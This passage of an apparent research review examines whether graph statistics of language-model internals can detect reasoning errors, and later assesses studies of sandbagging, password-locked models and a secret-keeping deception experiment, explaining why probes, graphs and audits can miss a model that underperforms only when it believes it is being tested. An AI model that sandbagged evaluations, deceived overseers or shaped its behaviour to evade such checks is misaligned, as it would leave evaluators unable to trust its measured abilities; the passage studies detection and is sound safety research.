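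The most extreme units, such as one whose first value is 1,000 times the usual size, may have no match. One could leave these out and test the remaining hubs. If the effect disappears, size remains the more likely explanation. One could also test a model that has no massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that they don't form if the attention layers have explicit learned biases. If such a model still has stable hubs whose removal disables it, massive activations can't be the reason.

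Even if removing hubs and removing matched controls did different amounts of damage, the role of the connections would still be uncertain. We can partly predict a hub from the units it correlates highly with, so its information is more likely to be available elsewhere. If only information mattered, we might expect removing a hub to do less damage than removing an isolated unit with the same variance.

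A more direct test would change the relationships between hubs while keeping each hub's usual range of values. In one run, all the hubs take their values from the same unrelated text. In a second run, each hub takes its values from a different text. Both runs remove the hubs' information about the current text, but only the second breaks the correlations between hubs. If the second run does much more damage, the model depends on the hubs varying together. Repeating the swap with control units would show how much damage comes merely from combinations of values that the model has never encountered.

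### What a lesion can't show about function

Qin and colleagues explicitly base their method on lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording tested this kind of inference in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), on a system that people already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a simple chip from the 1970s, and treated the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

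Some transistors were necessary for all three games, some for none and some for only one. Each transistor is a switch that helps with simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that aren't specific to any game. A game fails if it needs an operation that the missing transistor supports. It would therefore be wrong to call a transistor that is necessary only for Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might. The lesions correctly identified the necessary transistors, but the pattern of failures did not show what those transistors do.

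Zheng and colleagues report something similar to a Donkey Kong transistor. They fixed individual units of Qwen2.5-0.5B at values between −2 and 2, and found that one unit in layer 12, which they call a "STEM neuron", changed 3.57 times as many answers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as in the social sciences. But they searched for a selective unit, and the most selective of many will stand out even if the differences are mostly chance. The model may also assign lower probabilities to its STEM answers, in which case almost any disturbance would change more of them. Comparing this ratio with those of all the other units, on questions not used in the search, would address both problems.

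Larger lesions have the same limitation. If removing nine units reduces a model to guessing, the units may carry out a computation that every answer depends on, or they may keep the scale of the hidden state in the range that later layers were trained on. Research on massive activations went further by proposing a specific function for them and testing a prediction other than damage. If massive activations serve as a bias for attention, a model with a built-in bias should not need to develop them, and Sun and colleagues found that such models did not.

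## Can graph statistics detect faulty reasoning?

If a model's mistakes tend to come with unusual graphs, a program could flag suspect answers even if nobody knows why the graphs differ. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., ICLR 2026) presents such a program, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). CRV finds wrong reasoning steps better than the methods the paper compares it with. But in the one task where the researchers tested CRV without the features that describe how the nodes are connected, it kept most of its lead.

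### A graph for each reasoning step

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. For CRV, Zhao and colleagues collected chains from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three tasks: Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

1. Replace each of the model's 32 MLP layers with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active on any token.
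2. At the last token of each reasoning step, build an attribution graph with at most 4,096 features, and prune it.
3. Summarise the pruned graph in a fixed list of numbers.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

The classifier needs steps already labeled right or wrong. For the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, the researchers kept a label only if a larger Llama model and a checking program agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. They discarded every step after the first wrong one because it is unclear whether a step that calculates correctly from a wrong number counts as correct.

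The main measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. It is given here in percent, and guessing gives 50.

| Task | CRV | Best of ten other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 58.81 |
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 76.45 |
| GSM8K | 70.17 | 62.55 |

The best of the other methods in each row uses only the model's output scores and isn't trained on labelled steps. Two of the ten do learn from labels, both of them probes (small classifiers that read the model's hidden states), and they scored only 53 to 56. On two of the three tasks they did best with the token embeddings, before any layer had processed the text, which suggests that they were learning little about the model's computation. In a doctoral thesis at New York University, Anqi Zhang reports AUROC scores above 70 for probes that check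 intermediate steps in large reasoning models. Because the models differ, the scores aren't directly comparable, but CRV's lead over a stronger probe might be smaller.

### How much does topology add?

Zhao and colleagues sort CRV's numbers into three families, and only some of these numbers describe topology, the way the nodes are connected.

| Family | Main contents | Describes connections? |
|---|---|---|
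| Global statistics | active features, nodes left after pruning, probability of the top next token, entropy (how spread out the prediction is) | no |
| Node statistics | activation sizes, active features per layer, influence scores | only the influence scores |
| Topological statistics | number and weight of edges, density, degree, betweenness, separate pieces, path lengths | yes |

Some of the topological numbers duplicate one another. For a graph with N nodes and E edges, density is the share of possible edges that exist, E/(N(N − 1)). Average degree centrality is the average degree, 2E/N, divided by N − 1, so it is always twice the density.

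On the arithmetic task, the researchers removed one family at a time and retrained the classifier.

| Features used | AUROC | False-positive rate when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | 37.09% |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 | 44.54% |
| Without node statistics | 88.31 | 49.07% |
| Without topological statistics | 90.89 | 39.19% |

Topology adds the least, at 1.58 points. Without it, CRV still beats the best other method by 14.4 points, down from 16.0. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the state of key features matters more on this task than the overall structure of the graph.

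The test can understate the value of topology, because the remaining feature families may contain some of the same information. Influence scores, for example, also depend on the edges. A classifier trained on topology alone would show how well topology detects faulty reasoning by itself, and one trained only on output probabilities and activation sizes would show how much can be detected without a graph. The paper reports neither, and it reports the effect of removing feature families only for arithmetic.

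### A count of active features is mostly a count of words

For GSM8K, the researchers also report how far apart correct and wrong steps are on five selected statistics. Their measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a single statistic has an AUROC of

Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

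| Statistic | Cohen's d | Approximate AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Total active features | 0.855 | 73 |
| Features left after pruning | 0.719 | 69 |
| Mean influence | 0.662 | 68 |
| Density | 0.600 | 66 |
| Mean edge weight | 0.529 | 65 |

By this estimate, the first statistic alone would do as well as the whole classifier, which scored 70.17. A simpler classifier, logistic regression, reached 73.8 with the same inputs. The estimate is rough because the curves are not perfectly bell-shaped, but it makes it important to know what the first statistic measures.

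The total number of active features almost certainly measures text length. With 128 features in each of 32 layers, a token can have at most 4,096 active features. The totals on GSM8K run from about 0.5 to 2 million, which at that maximum corresponds to roughly 120 to 490 tokens of question and reasoning so far.

Length could predict errors here partly because of how the researchers prepared the data. They kept each solution only up to its first wrong step, so that step always has more text before it than the correct steps from the same solution. Solutions without errors also contribute late steps that are correct, which weakens the pattern but doesn't remove it.

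Text length can also affect the topological statistics. Each graph includes at most 4,096 features, which is 0.8% of the active features in a text with 500,000 of them and 0.2% in a text with two million. Graphs of longer texts therefore tend to include a smaller share of the active features, which could change the density or the number of nodes left after pruning even if the computation is equally sound.

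Another of the paper's tests suggests that CRV often detects a risk of error instead of the error itself. The researchers rebuilt the graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step under test. On GSM8K the AUROC was 70.32, slightly higher than with the original graphs. On arithmetic it fell from 92.47 to 85.95, and on Boolean expressions from 75.87 to 68.66. The model may already be preparing its mistake at that point, but the earlier graphs can't show the model making it. Difficulty and position in the text would be detectable in both sets of graphs.

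Length is unlikely to explain all of CRV's lead. Zhao and colleagues split the arithmetic results by the number of operators in the expression, and CRV still led at five, seven and ten operators. This controls for one kind of difficulty, but steps within each group still vary in how early or late they come.

### 79,000 false alarms

An alarm is less useful when errors are rare, but AUROC doesn't reflect this. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps are wrong, so 100,000 steps contain about 200 errors. CRV catches 190 of them only at a false-positive rate of 79.17%, which means flagging about 79,000 of the 99,800 correct steps. Only one alarm in 417 is real. Flagging the same number of steps at random would catch about 158 errors.

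| Task | Errors in 100,000 steps | Errors caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 200 | 190 | 79,012 | 0.24% |
| Arithmetic | 1,200 | 1,140 | 36,645 | 3.0% |
| GSM8K | 6,600 | 6,270 | 74,356 | 7.8% |

For half of the Boolean alarms to be real at this catch rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.19%. Another option is to check only the most suspicious steps and miss more errors. On arithmetic, the precision (the share of alarms that are real), averaged over all catch rates, is about 29% for the main classifier and 44% for a random forest, which also uses decision trees. That could help in choosing which steps to check by hand. On Boolean expressions, the main classifier's average precision is below 1%.

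The Boolean false-positive rate is also unstable. The test set is a fifth of the data and contains only about 50 errors, so the two or three that are hardest to detect determine the threshold for catching 95% of them. When the researchers trained the transcoders further on chat data, the rate dropped from 79.17% to 66.82%, while the AUROC rose by only 0.17 points.

The error rates depend partly on the labelling. Zhao and colleagues generated 10,000 Boolean expressions at each of the three harder levels, and the model's accuracy implies about 3,900 wrong answers. The data contain only about 250 wrong steps, so most of the solutions with wrong answers have no labelled error. The researchers acknowledge that requiring two methods to agree probably removes ambiguous errors more often than correct steps. If the data included all 3,900 errors, about 3% of steps would be wrong and, at the same detection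 rates, one alarm in 28 would be real. Ambiguous errors might be harder to detect, though.

GSM8K has the opposite problem, because its data contain about 577 steps labelled wrong, although the model answered only about 319 of the 1,319 test questions wrongly. The researchers kept at most one such step per solution, so at least 250 of them must come from solutions that reached the right answer, assuming one solution per question. The model may have recovered from a slip, or the larger model may have labelled a correct step as wrong. Human annotators agreed with the larger model on 84.1% of a sample of about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, but the researchers describe no such check for GSM8K.

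### Do the signs of error transfer?

If faulty reasoning had a characteristic graph, a classifier trained on one task should work on another. Mostly it didn't.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

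Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors have different structural signs in different tasks. But a classifier that relied on length would also fail to transfer, because a text of 300 tokens might be long for one task and short for another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested ways of predicting whether a model's answers to competition mathematics are right. Length was a strong predictor within the paper's main data but transferred worst of the signals it measured. The poor transfer of Zhao and colleagues' classifiers therefore fits both explanations. The classifier trained on all three tasks did nearly as well on arithmetic and GSM8K as the specialised ones, so a single detector may work on several tasks if it is trained on labelled errors from each.

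### Two repaired calculations

The researchers also claim, based on two interventions, that the signs of error help cause the errors. In the first, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) but multiplied 7 by 14 too early and got 105. CRV flagged the step, and a last-layer feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In the second, the model evaluated −(5 + 4 × 9) as −42, and amplifying a multiplication feature corrected this to −41.

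Both published attempts to repair an error succeeded, but two chosen examples aren't enough to estimate a success rate. The paper calls them a proof of concept and doesn't report how many other errors the researchers tried to repair. It also doesn't test whether changing other equally active features would have the same effect, or whether the same change would spoil correct steps.

The examples also give little evidence about topology. The clue in the first was the activation of a single feature, which one can read from a transcoder without computing any edges. Suppressing a multiplication feature makes the model less likely to multiply, which is good evidence about that feature but doesn't show that density or betweenness had anything to do with the mistake. To test the general claim, one would intervene on features chosen by a fixed rule in several hundred flagged steps, then count both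 the errors fixed and the correct steps made wrong.

### Related detectors from 2026

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of CRV, though the two papers share an author. It builds a graph for each line of code that Gemma 2 2B writes in Python, Java or C++, and reports that the graphs predict correctness better than methods based on outputs or hidden states. The total number of active features again differs between correct and wrong lines (d = 0.498). GPT-4o supplied the correctness labels, although one could also check code by running it.

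*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs of correct and wrong answers by Llama 3 8B to questions about retrieved documents, with tokens as nodes. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths, denser connections and a lower maximum PageRank, which the researchers interpret as deeper reasoning that relies less on a single hub.

Longer answers could produce two of these three differences. PageRank scores add up to 1, so the average score in a graph of N nodes is 1/N, and the highest score tends to fall as the graph gains nodes. The longest path tends to grow. The higher density is harder to explain this way, because larger graphs are usually sparser. The paper's interpretation of another measure is confusing, because it defines the measure as the share of three-node patterns in which two nodes point to the same third node, but describes a high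 value as information spreading out to several nodes.

Guo and colleagues compared their detector only with the model's own judgement of its answers, which it beat by an average of 11.53% in accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The detector receives each node's type, such as question or answer token, and sums information over all nodes, so it could learn to count the tokens in the answer.

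Guo and colleagues also raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions by making the model attend more to the question and, in early layers, less to the documents. This improvement supports their finding about which parts of the text influence the answer, but it doesn't test the graph statistics.

Hubs in attribution graphs may reflect ordinary features of text. *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) combined attribution graphs over whole reasoning chains and found that spaces, full stops and "the" were consistently among the tokens with the highest in-degree. A statistic such as maximum degree might therefore partly measure how a step is punctuated.

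Even a perfect detector of wrong steps would not show whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can reach a correct answer by a different route from the one it describes. The paper compares a graph based on the model's internal features with one based on the written sentences, and treats a mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. It also notes that checking each step's circuit, as CRV does, has so far been limited to short chains because it takes so much computation.

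### Which baselines would settle it?

A graph statistic can predict errors well just because it rises with difficulty. Suppose half of all reasoning steps are easy, with graphs of 1,000 nodes and a 1% error rate, and half are hard, with graphs of 2,000 nodes and a 10% error rate. Ranking steps by node count gives an AUROC of 72, about the same as CRV's score on GSM8K. But node count doesn't predict errors among steps of equal difficulty, and removing nodes would not prevent any errors.

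There is good reason to suspect something similar in real data. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models generally fail more often on mathematics problems with longer statements and longer reference solutions. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) draws graphs of the written steps and analyzes which features a classifier relies on. A step's relative position accounted for 54.9% of the importance in correct chains and 22.8% in incorrect ones, where connections mattered more. Correcting for length can reverse a conclusion, as in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), where it changed the sign of the correlation between difficulty and a geometric measure of a model's hidden states.

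For CRV, the test would be to train the same classifier on progressively richer inputs and see what each addition gains.

1. Text length, length of the current step, and position in the solution.
2. Difficulty, such as the number of operators left to evaluate, or how often the model fails when it attempts the same problem repeatedly.
3. Output probabilities, activation sizes and active features per layer, which require no edges.
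4. The number of nodes and edges.
5. Density, degree, betweenness and path lengths.

All steps from one problem should go in either the training data or the test data, and resampling whole problems would show how uncertain each gain is. A stricter test would compare correct and wrong steps at the same position in different attempts at the same problem, which would hold most of the difficulty constant.

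If the last addition still helps, one could rewire each graph while keeping its degrees and the order of its layers, then recompute the statistics and retrain the classifier. If the classifier does equally well on the rewired graphs, the particular arrangement of the edges doesn't improve the prediction. Most of this work needs no new graphs, because Zhao and colleagues have already computed the statistics for nearly 300,000 steps.

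## Can graph structure support a conclusion about safety?

Graph structure can help researchers find parts of a model worth intervening on. With much more testing, it might also serve as a warning sign, but a normal-looking graph can't show that a model is safe.

A claim that a graph pattern is a sign of bad behaviour, such as a reasoning error, must be tested on cases where people already know whether the behaviour is present. The pattern must also be a reliable sign in new models and prompts, and it must not appear when the cause is harmless.

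A researcher who claims that a graph shows where to intervene has to test the claim by intervening. Changing the parts chosen from the graph should change the bad behaviour more than changing comparable parts does, and should do little other damage. The researcher doesn't have to know why the intervention works.

The hardest claim to support is that a model has no bad behaviour. It requires evidence that the method would have found such behaviour if the model had it.

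### Honest and sandbagged runs

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) supports these claims to very different degrees. Sandbagging matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. The researchers gave four models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, the same 400 MMLU questions under two prompts, one with an instruction to answer correctly and one with an incentive to answer wrongly. They drew a functional graph for each prompt.

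1. Record each attention head's output at the last token of the prompt, for every question.
2. For each pair of heads, find the combinations of their outputs that correlate most strongly across questions. Turn these correlations ρ into one weight, S = −½ Σ log(1 − ρ²).
3. Keep the 25% of pairs with the highest weights as edges, and treat all edges as equal.
4. Divide the heads into communities using honest runs on 400 other questions, and keep these communities fixed.
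5. For each head, count the edges to its own community and divide by the number of other heads.

The researchers chose a density of 25% because it is the midpoint of the range that most brain studies use. They also ranked the heads by how much this last number changed. The rankings at densities from 15% to 35% had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with the ranking at 25%, so the threshold seems to matter less here than in many other graphs.

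The average of the number in step 5 fell under sandbagging in all 16 combinations of four models and four community-finding programs. In Mistral-24B with the Louvain program, it fell from 0.070 to 0.059. Both graphs connect exactly a quarter of all pairs, so dividing by 0.25 gives the share of edges inside communities, which fell from 28% to 24%. The smallest fall in this share was from 22.3% to 21.0%, in Qwen3-32B with the Leiden program.

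Because the number of edges is fixed, every edge lost inside a community reappears between communities. Niyigaba and colleagues describe the fall as reduced connectivity within communities, but the correlations there may not have weakened if those between communities grew stronger. The heads may also have formed new groups that are just as tightly linked. Fitting communities to the sandbagging runs as well would help distinguish these possibilities.

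The four programs analyse the same graphs, so 16 falls out of 16 are closer to four independent results than to 16. If each model were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would fall by chance one time in 16. Comparing the size of the falls with the effect of harmless prompt changes is therefore more informative.

### How thin is the margin?

The main control was a paraphrase of the honest prompt. The table shows the range of changes in the number from step 5 across the four programs, in percentage points.

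| Model | Sandbagging prompt | Paraphrased honest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | −1.66 to −1.08 | −0.24 to −0.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.70 to −0.31 | −0.08 to −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.27 to −0.69 | −0.03 to +0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.55 to −0.50 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The largest change in connectivity under the paraphrase was 0.24 points, and the smallest fall under sandbagging was 0.31, so a single alarm threshold for all models would have little room for error. But the two figures come from different models. Within the same model and program, sandbagging always changed connectivity more than four times as much as the paraphrase did.

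One paraphrase is too few to estimate how much harmless rewording can change the graph. The researchers also tried five other prompts in Mistral and Qwen, which asked the model to act as a teacher, treat the question as a practice quiz, compare the options carefully, answer at random or refuse to answer. These prompts changed connectivity by −0.18 to +0.21 points. The random-answer prompt is the most useful because it makes a model do badly without avoiding the right answers. It lowered connectivity by at most 0.15 points in Mistral and mostly raised it in Qwen.

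Questions that are too hard for the model would be another good control, because they would show whether connectivity also falls when the model tries to answer correctly but can't. A harmless request for a wrong answer, such as a false option for a quiz, would also be useful. If connectivity fell in that case, the graph would be detecting the deliberate choice of a wrong answer, whatever the reason for it.

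Models told to underperform may also favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers, as *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports for small models. A model that mostly picks the same letter relies less on the question, and that alone could change which heads vary together. Position can't fully explain the larger models' results, because three of the four scored between 6.5% and 18% on a set of school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%. To score that low, a model has to recognise many of the right answers and avoid them. Reporting how often each model chose each letter would show how much position contributed.

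### Removing the heads that lost connections

The interventions provide stronger evidence. In each community, Niyigaba and colleagues picked the heads that had lost the most edges to that community. They set these heads' outputs to zero at the last token of the sandbagging prompt, and compared the results with ablating 20 random sets of heads, 20 sets with the same number of heads in each layer, and 20 sets with similar degrees. In all 16 combinations, ablating the chosen heads recovered more of the hidden ability than ablating the average set of each kind. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

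The amount of ability recovered varied between models and between the study's tests. In Mistral, accuracy on MMLU rose by 12 to 29 points, while random heads gave no gain on average. In Mistral and Qwen, heads matched by layer and by the size of their output did not reproduce the recovery. Few studies that remove hubs include such a control.

A higher score doesn't always mean that the model is using its knowledge again. If a model avoids the right answers, anything that makes it guess instead will raise its score to 25%. On the science questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 6.5% to 21.5% when the researchers ablated the chosen heads and also started the model's reply with a phrase committing it to a correct answer, but this is still lower than guessing would score. In Mistral and Qwen, ablation alone raised accuracy far above 25% on all three question sets, so those models must have used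 what they knew.

The researchers acknowledge that they haven't established a causal relationship between graphs and sandbagging. As with the removal of hubs, the ablations show that the chosen heads matter, but not that their connections do. If a head picked up the instruction to answer wrongly, its activity would change, which could weaken its correlations with the rest of its community. Ablating the head would keep the instruction from reaching later layers. The graph would then be a good way to find the head even if the change in its correlations had no effect of its own.

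### Models trained to underperform

Most of the study's tests used prompted sandbagging, in which the model is told to do badly. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against treating an objective supplied by a prompt as the model's own. The distinction matters because an evaluator can delete an instruction from a prompt more easily than they can remove a tendency that comes from training.

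Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models trained to underperform. Their "password-locked" models answer correctly only if the prompt contains a password. Their "circuit-broken" models received further training that makes their internal activity differ when the password is missing. An evaluator wouldn't know the password, so the researchers obtained partly honest runs by writing the start of the model's reply, a technique called prefill.

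In the four models the researchers examined most closely, adding the ablation to prefill or to worked examples raised accuracy by 0 to 1.35 points. Training small adjustments to the chosen heads beat fine-tuning in three of the four models. But in three of the four, either prefill or worked examples, which need no graph, did about as well as training the heads or better. The exception was a circuit-broken model, where training the heads gave 39% and the better of the two prompts gave 28%.

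Some of the benefit of training doesn't depend on choosing the right heads. On MMLU with prompted sandbagging, training the same kind of adjustment on random heads gave about two thirds of the gain in Mistral and half of it in Qwen.

The best evidence that the graph adds something in trained models is a comparison with a simpler method, which chooses heads by how much their activity changes between honest and sandbagging runs. In each of nine trained models, ablating heads chosen using the graph gave higher accuracy than ablating heads chosen by the simpler method. The median advantage was only 2.3 points, but it was 32 points in one model and 50 in another. The graph method may therefore be very useful for some kinds of trained sandbagging and nearly useless for others, and nobody yet knows how to tell which in advance.

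### Two hubs and a secret word

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used hubs to choose where to intervene. They gave Qwen3-4B a secret word and told it to keep the word hidden. They then asked for the word and counted the response as deceptive if the model didn't reveal it. They found 112 features that could change the outcome and drew a graph of the ten most common. Two of the ten, labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", fed into far more of the other features than the rest did.

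Suppressing both hubs made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously kept it secret. Suppressing two of the other eight features did so 45.8% of the time, averaged over all 28 pairs. This is a demanding comparison because these control features also affect secrecy. But Lim and colleagues changed each feature by five times its own activity, so more active features received larger changes, and they didn't match the pairs for activity.

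Amplifying all ten features made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had kept it secret. This makes the hubs' role less clear, because amplifying them should make the model more secretive. Large changes to these features in either direction can apparently disrupt secrecy. A well-behaved assistant should also be able to keep a secret when instructed to, so finding these features in a graph doesn't show that anything is wrong with the model.

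### Why detection is harder than removal

The sandbagging study shows a difference between two conditions that the researchers set up. An evaluator usually has one model and doesn't know which condition it is in. The study's graphs also combine hundreds of questions, so they can't be used to flag a single answer. The study reports no false-alarm rate for unfamiliar models.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a blind test of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two trained to sandbag and three benign ones with odd habits such as double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging. The second team classified one of the five correctly using transcripts, prompts and probes of the models' activity, and two once it could also train the models. The probes correctly indicated sandbagging in one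 model, but harmless habits also triggered them.

Removing the sandbagging was much easier. Training on a single correct demonstration from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved benign models too, so a rise in accuracy didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Likewise, the recovery in the graph study doesn't prove sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues tried several more methods after learning the answers, and caution that success then is only weak evidence that a method would have worked without them. All the graph results so far come from people who knew which runs or models were sandbagging.

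Realistic test cases are also scarce. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are valuable but insufficient.

### Why a normal-looking graph can't clear a model

Suppose an evaluator draws a model's graph and finds no suspicious hub and no unusual drop in connectivity. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the logical problem exactly. Let φ(s) be the model's internal representation in situation s, and p a measurement of it. If

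p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂))

then the two representations must differ. But if the measurements are equal, the representations may still differ, unless p never gives two different representations the same result.

Different computations often look the same in a graph. In the sandbagging study, two heads stay connected no matter how much their correlation falls, as long as it remains in the top quarter. And if one community loses ten edges while another gains ten, the average connectivity doesn't change.

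Attribution graphs also have gaps, so in the malware request described earlier, a search for malware features would have found little on the disguised words. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that a mechanism missing from a substitute such as a transcoder may still exist in the original model. They recommend stating what share of the model an analysis covered. For example, an evaluator might report finding no deception circuit among the top 10% of nodes and edges, rather than that none exists.

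Looking for features with alarming labels is unreliable too. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined transcripts in which models plainly lied during a game. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the transcripts, and only a feature for secrecy was reliably active.

Even a complete graph can fail to reveal redundant pathways. GPT-2 small has three heads that help it name the right person in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. The paper proves that a perfectly dormant backup can match a head that does nothing in both its activity and the effect of ablating it alone. Its method finds the eight backups well,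 but it must first be given the three main heads, and an evaluator looking for an unknown harmful mechanism would not know which heads to supply.

A mechanism can also be spread too thinly to have a hub. If a behaviour depends on 1,000 edges that each carry 0.1% of the effect, pruning may remove them all. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small subgraph can reproduce the most probable part of a model's output. A harmful reply with a probability of one in 1,000 may lie outside that part, yet a model that answers a million similar requests would give it about 1,000 times.

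Finally, the behaviour may not occur on the test prompts. A model might sandbag only when it believes a test measures dangerous abilities. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment that presents ordinary data-analysis questions as part of a fictional test of whether a model could sabotage research. The researchers then train the model on invented documents that support this story, and check whether it starts to underperform. A model that sandbags only when it believes the story will have a normal-looking graph on an ordinary exam, because it answers that exam honestly. Weight graphs don't depend on prompts, so they avoid this problem, but they don't show which connections the model uses.

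Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about interpretability as a whole. It says current methods fall very far short of the confidence needed to be a major part of the case that a model is safe.

### What a clean graph could add

The best reply is that no other method can show that a model is safe either. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that behavioural tests show only what a model does in the test environment and can't rule out hidden objectives. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to be highly reliable for systems far smarter than people, but he thinks interpretability can still help if it tends to fail in different cases from other methods.

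Suppose 100 of 1,000 models sandbag, and a graph check catches 60% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. Then 40 sandbagging models and 810 others pass, so the share that sandbag falls from 10% of all models to 4.7% of those that pass. If a behavioural test has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the graph check, the share falls to 2.1% among models that pass both. But if both tests pass exactly the same models, the share stays at 4.7%.

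A clean graph is therefore some evidence of safety, but its value depends on how often the check catches sandbagging and on whether its errors overlap with those of other tests. Nobody has measured either for the connectivity signal. One team could measure both by training many models with and without hidden behaviours. These behaviours would include harmless quirks, behaviours with backup pathways and behaviours spread over many weak connections. A second team would then apply the graph check blind, alongside probes and behavioural tests, and record which models each method missed.

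This would take many models. If the graph check caught all of 20 sandbagging models, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because a check that misses 14% would catch all 20 about one time in 20. We could say with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1% only if it caught all of about 300 sandbagging models. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of sandbagging that the first team thought to include.

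For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train away potential sandbagging using correct demonstrations from the test itself. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to establish whether it was sandbagging. The graph method would be most useful where such training fails, or where evaluators can read a model's activity but can't train it.
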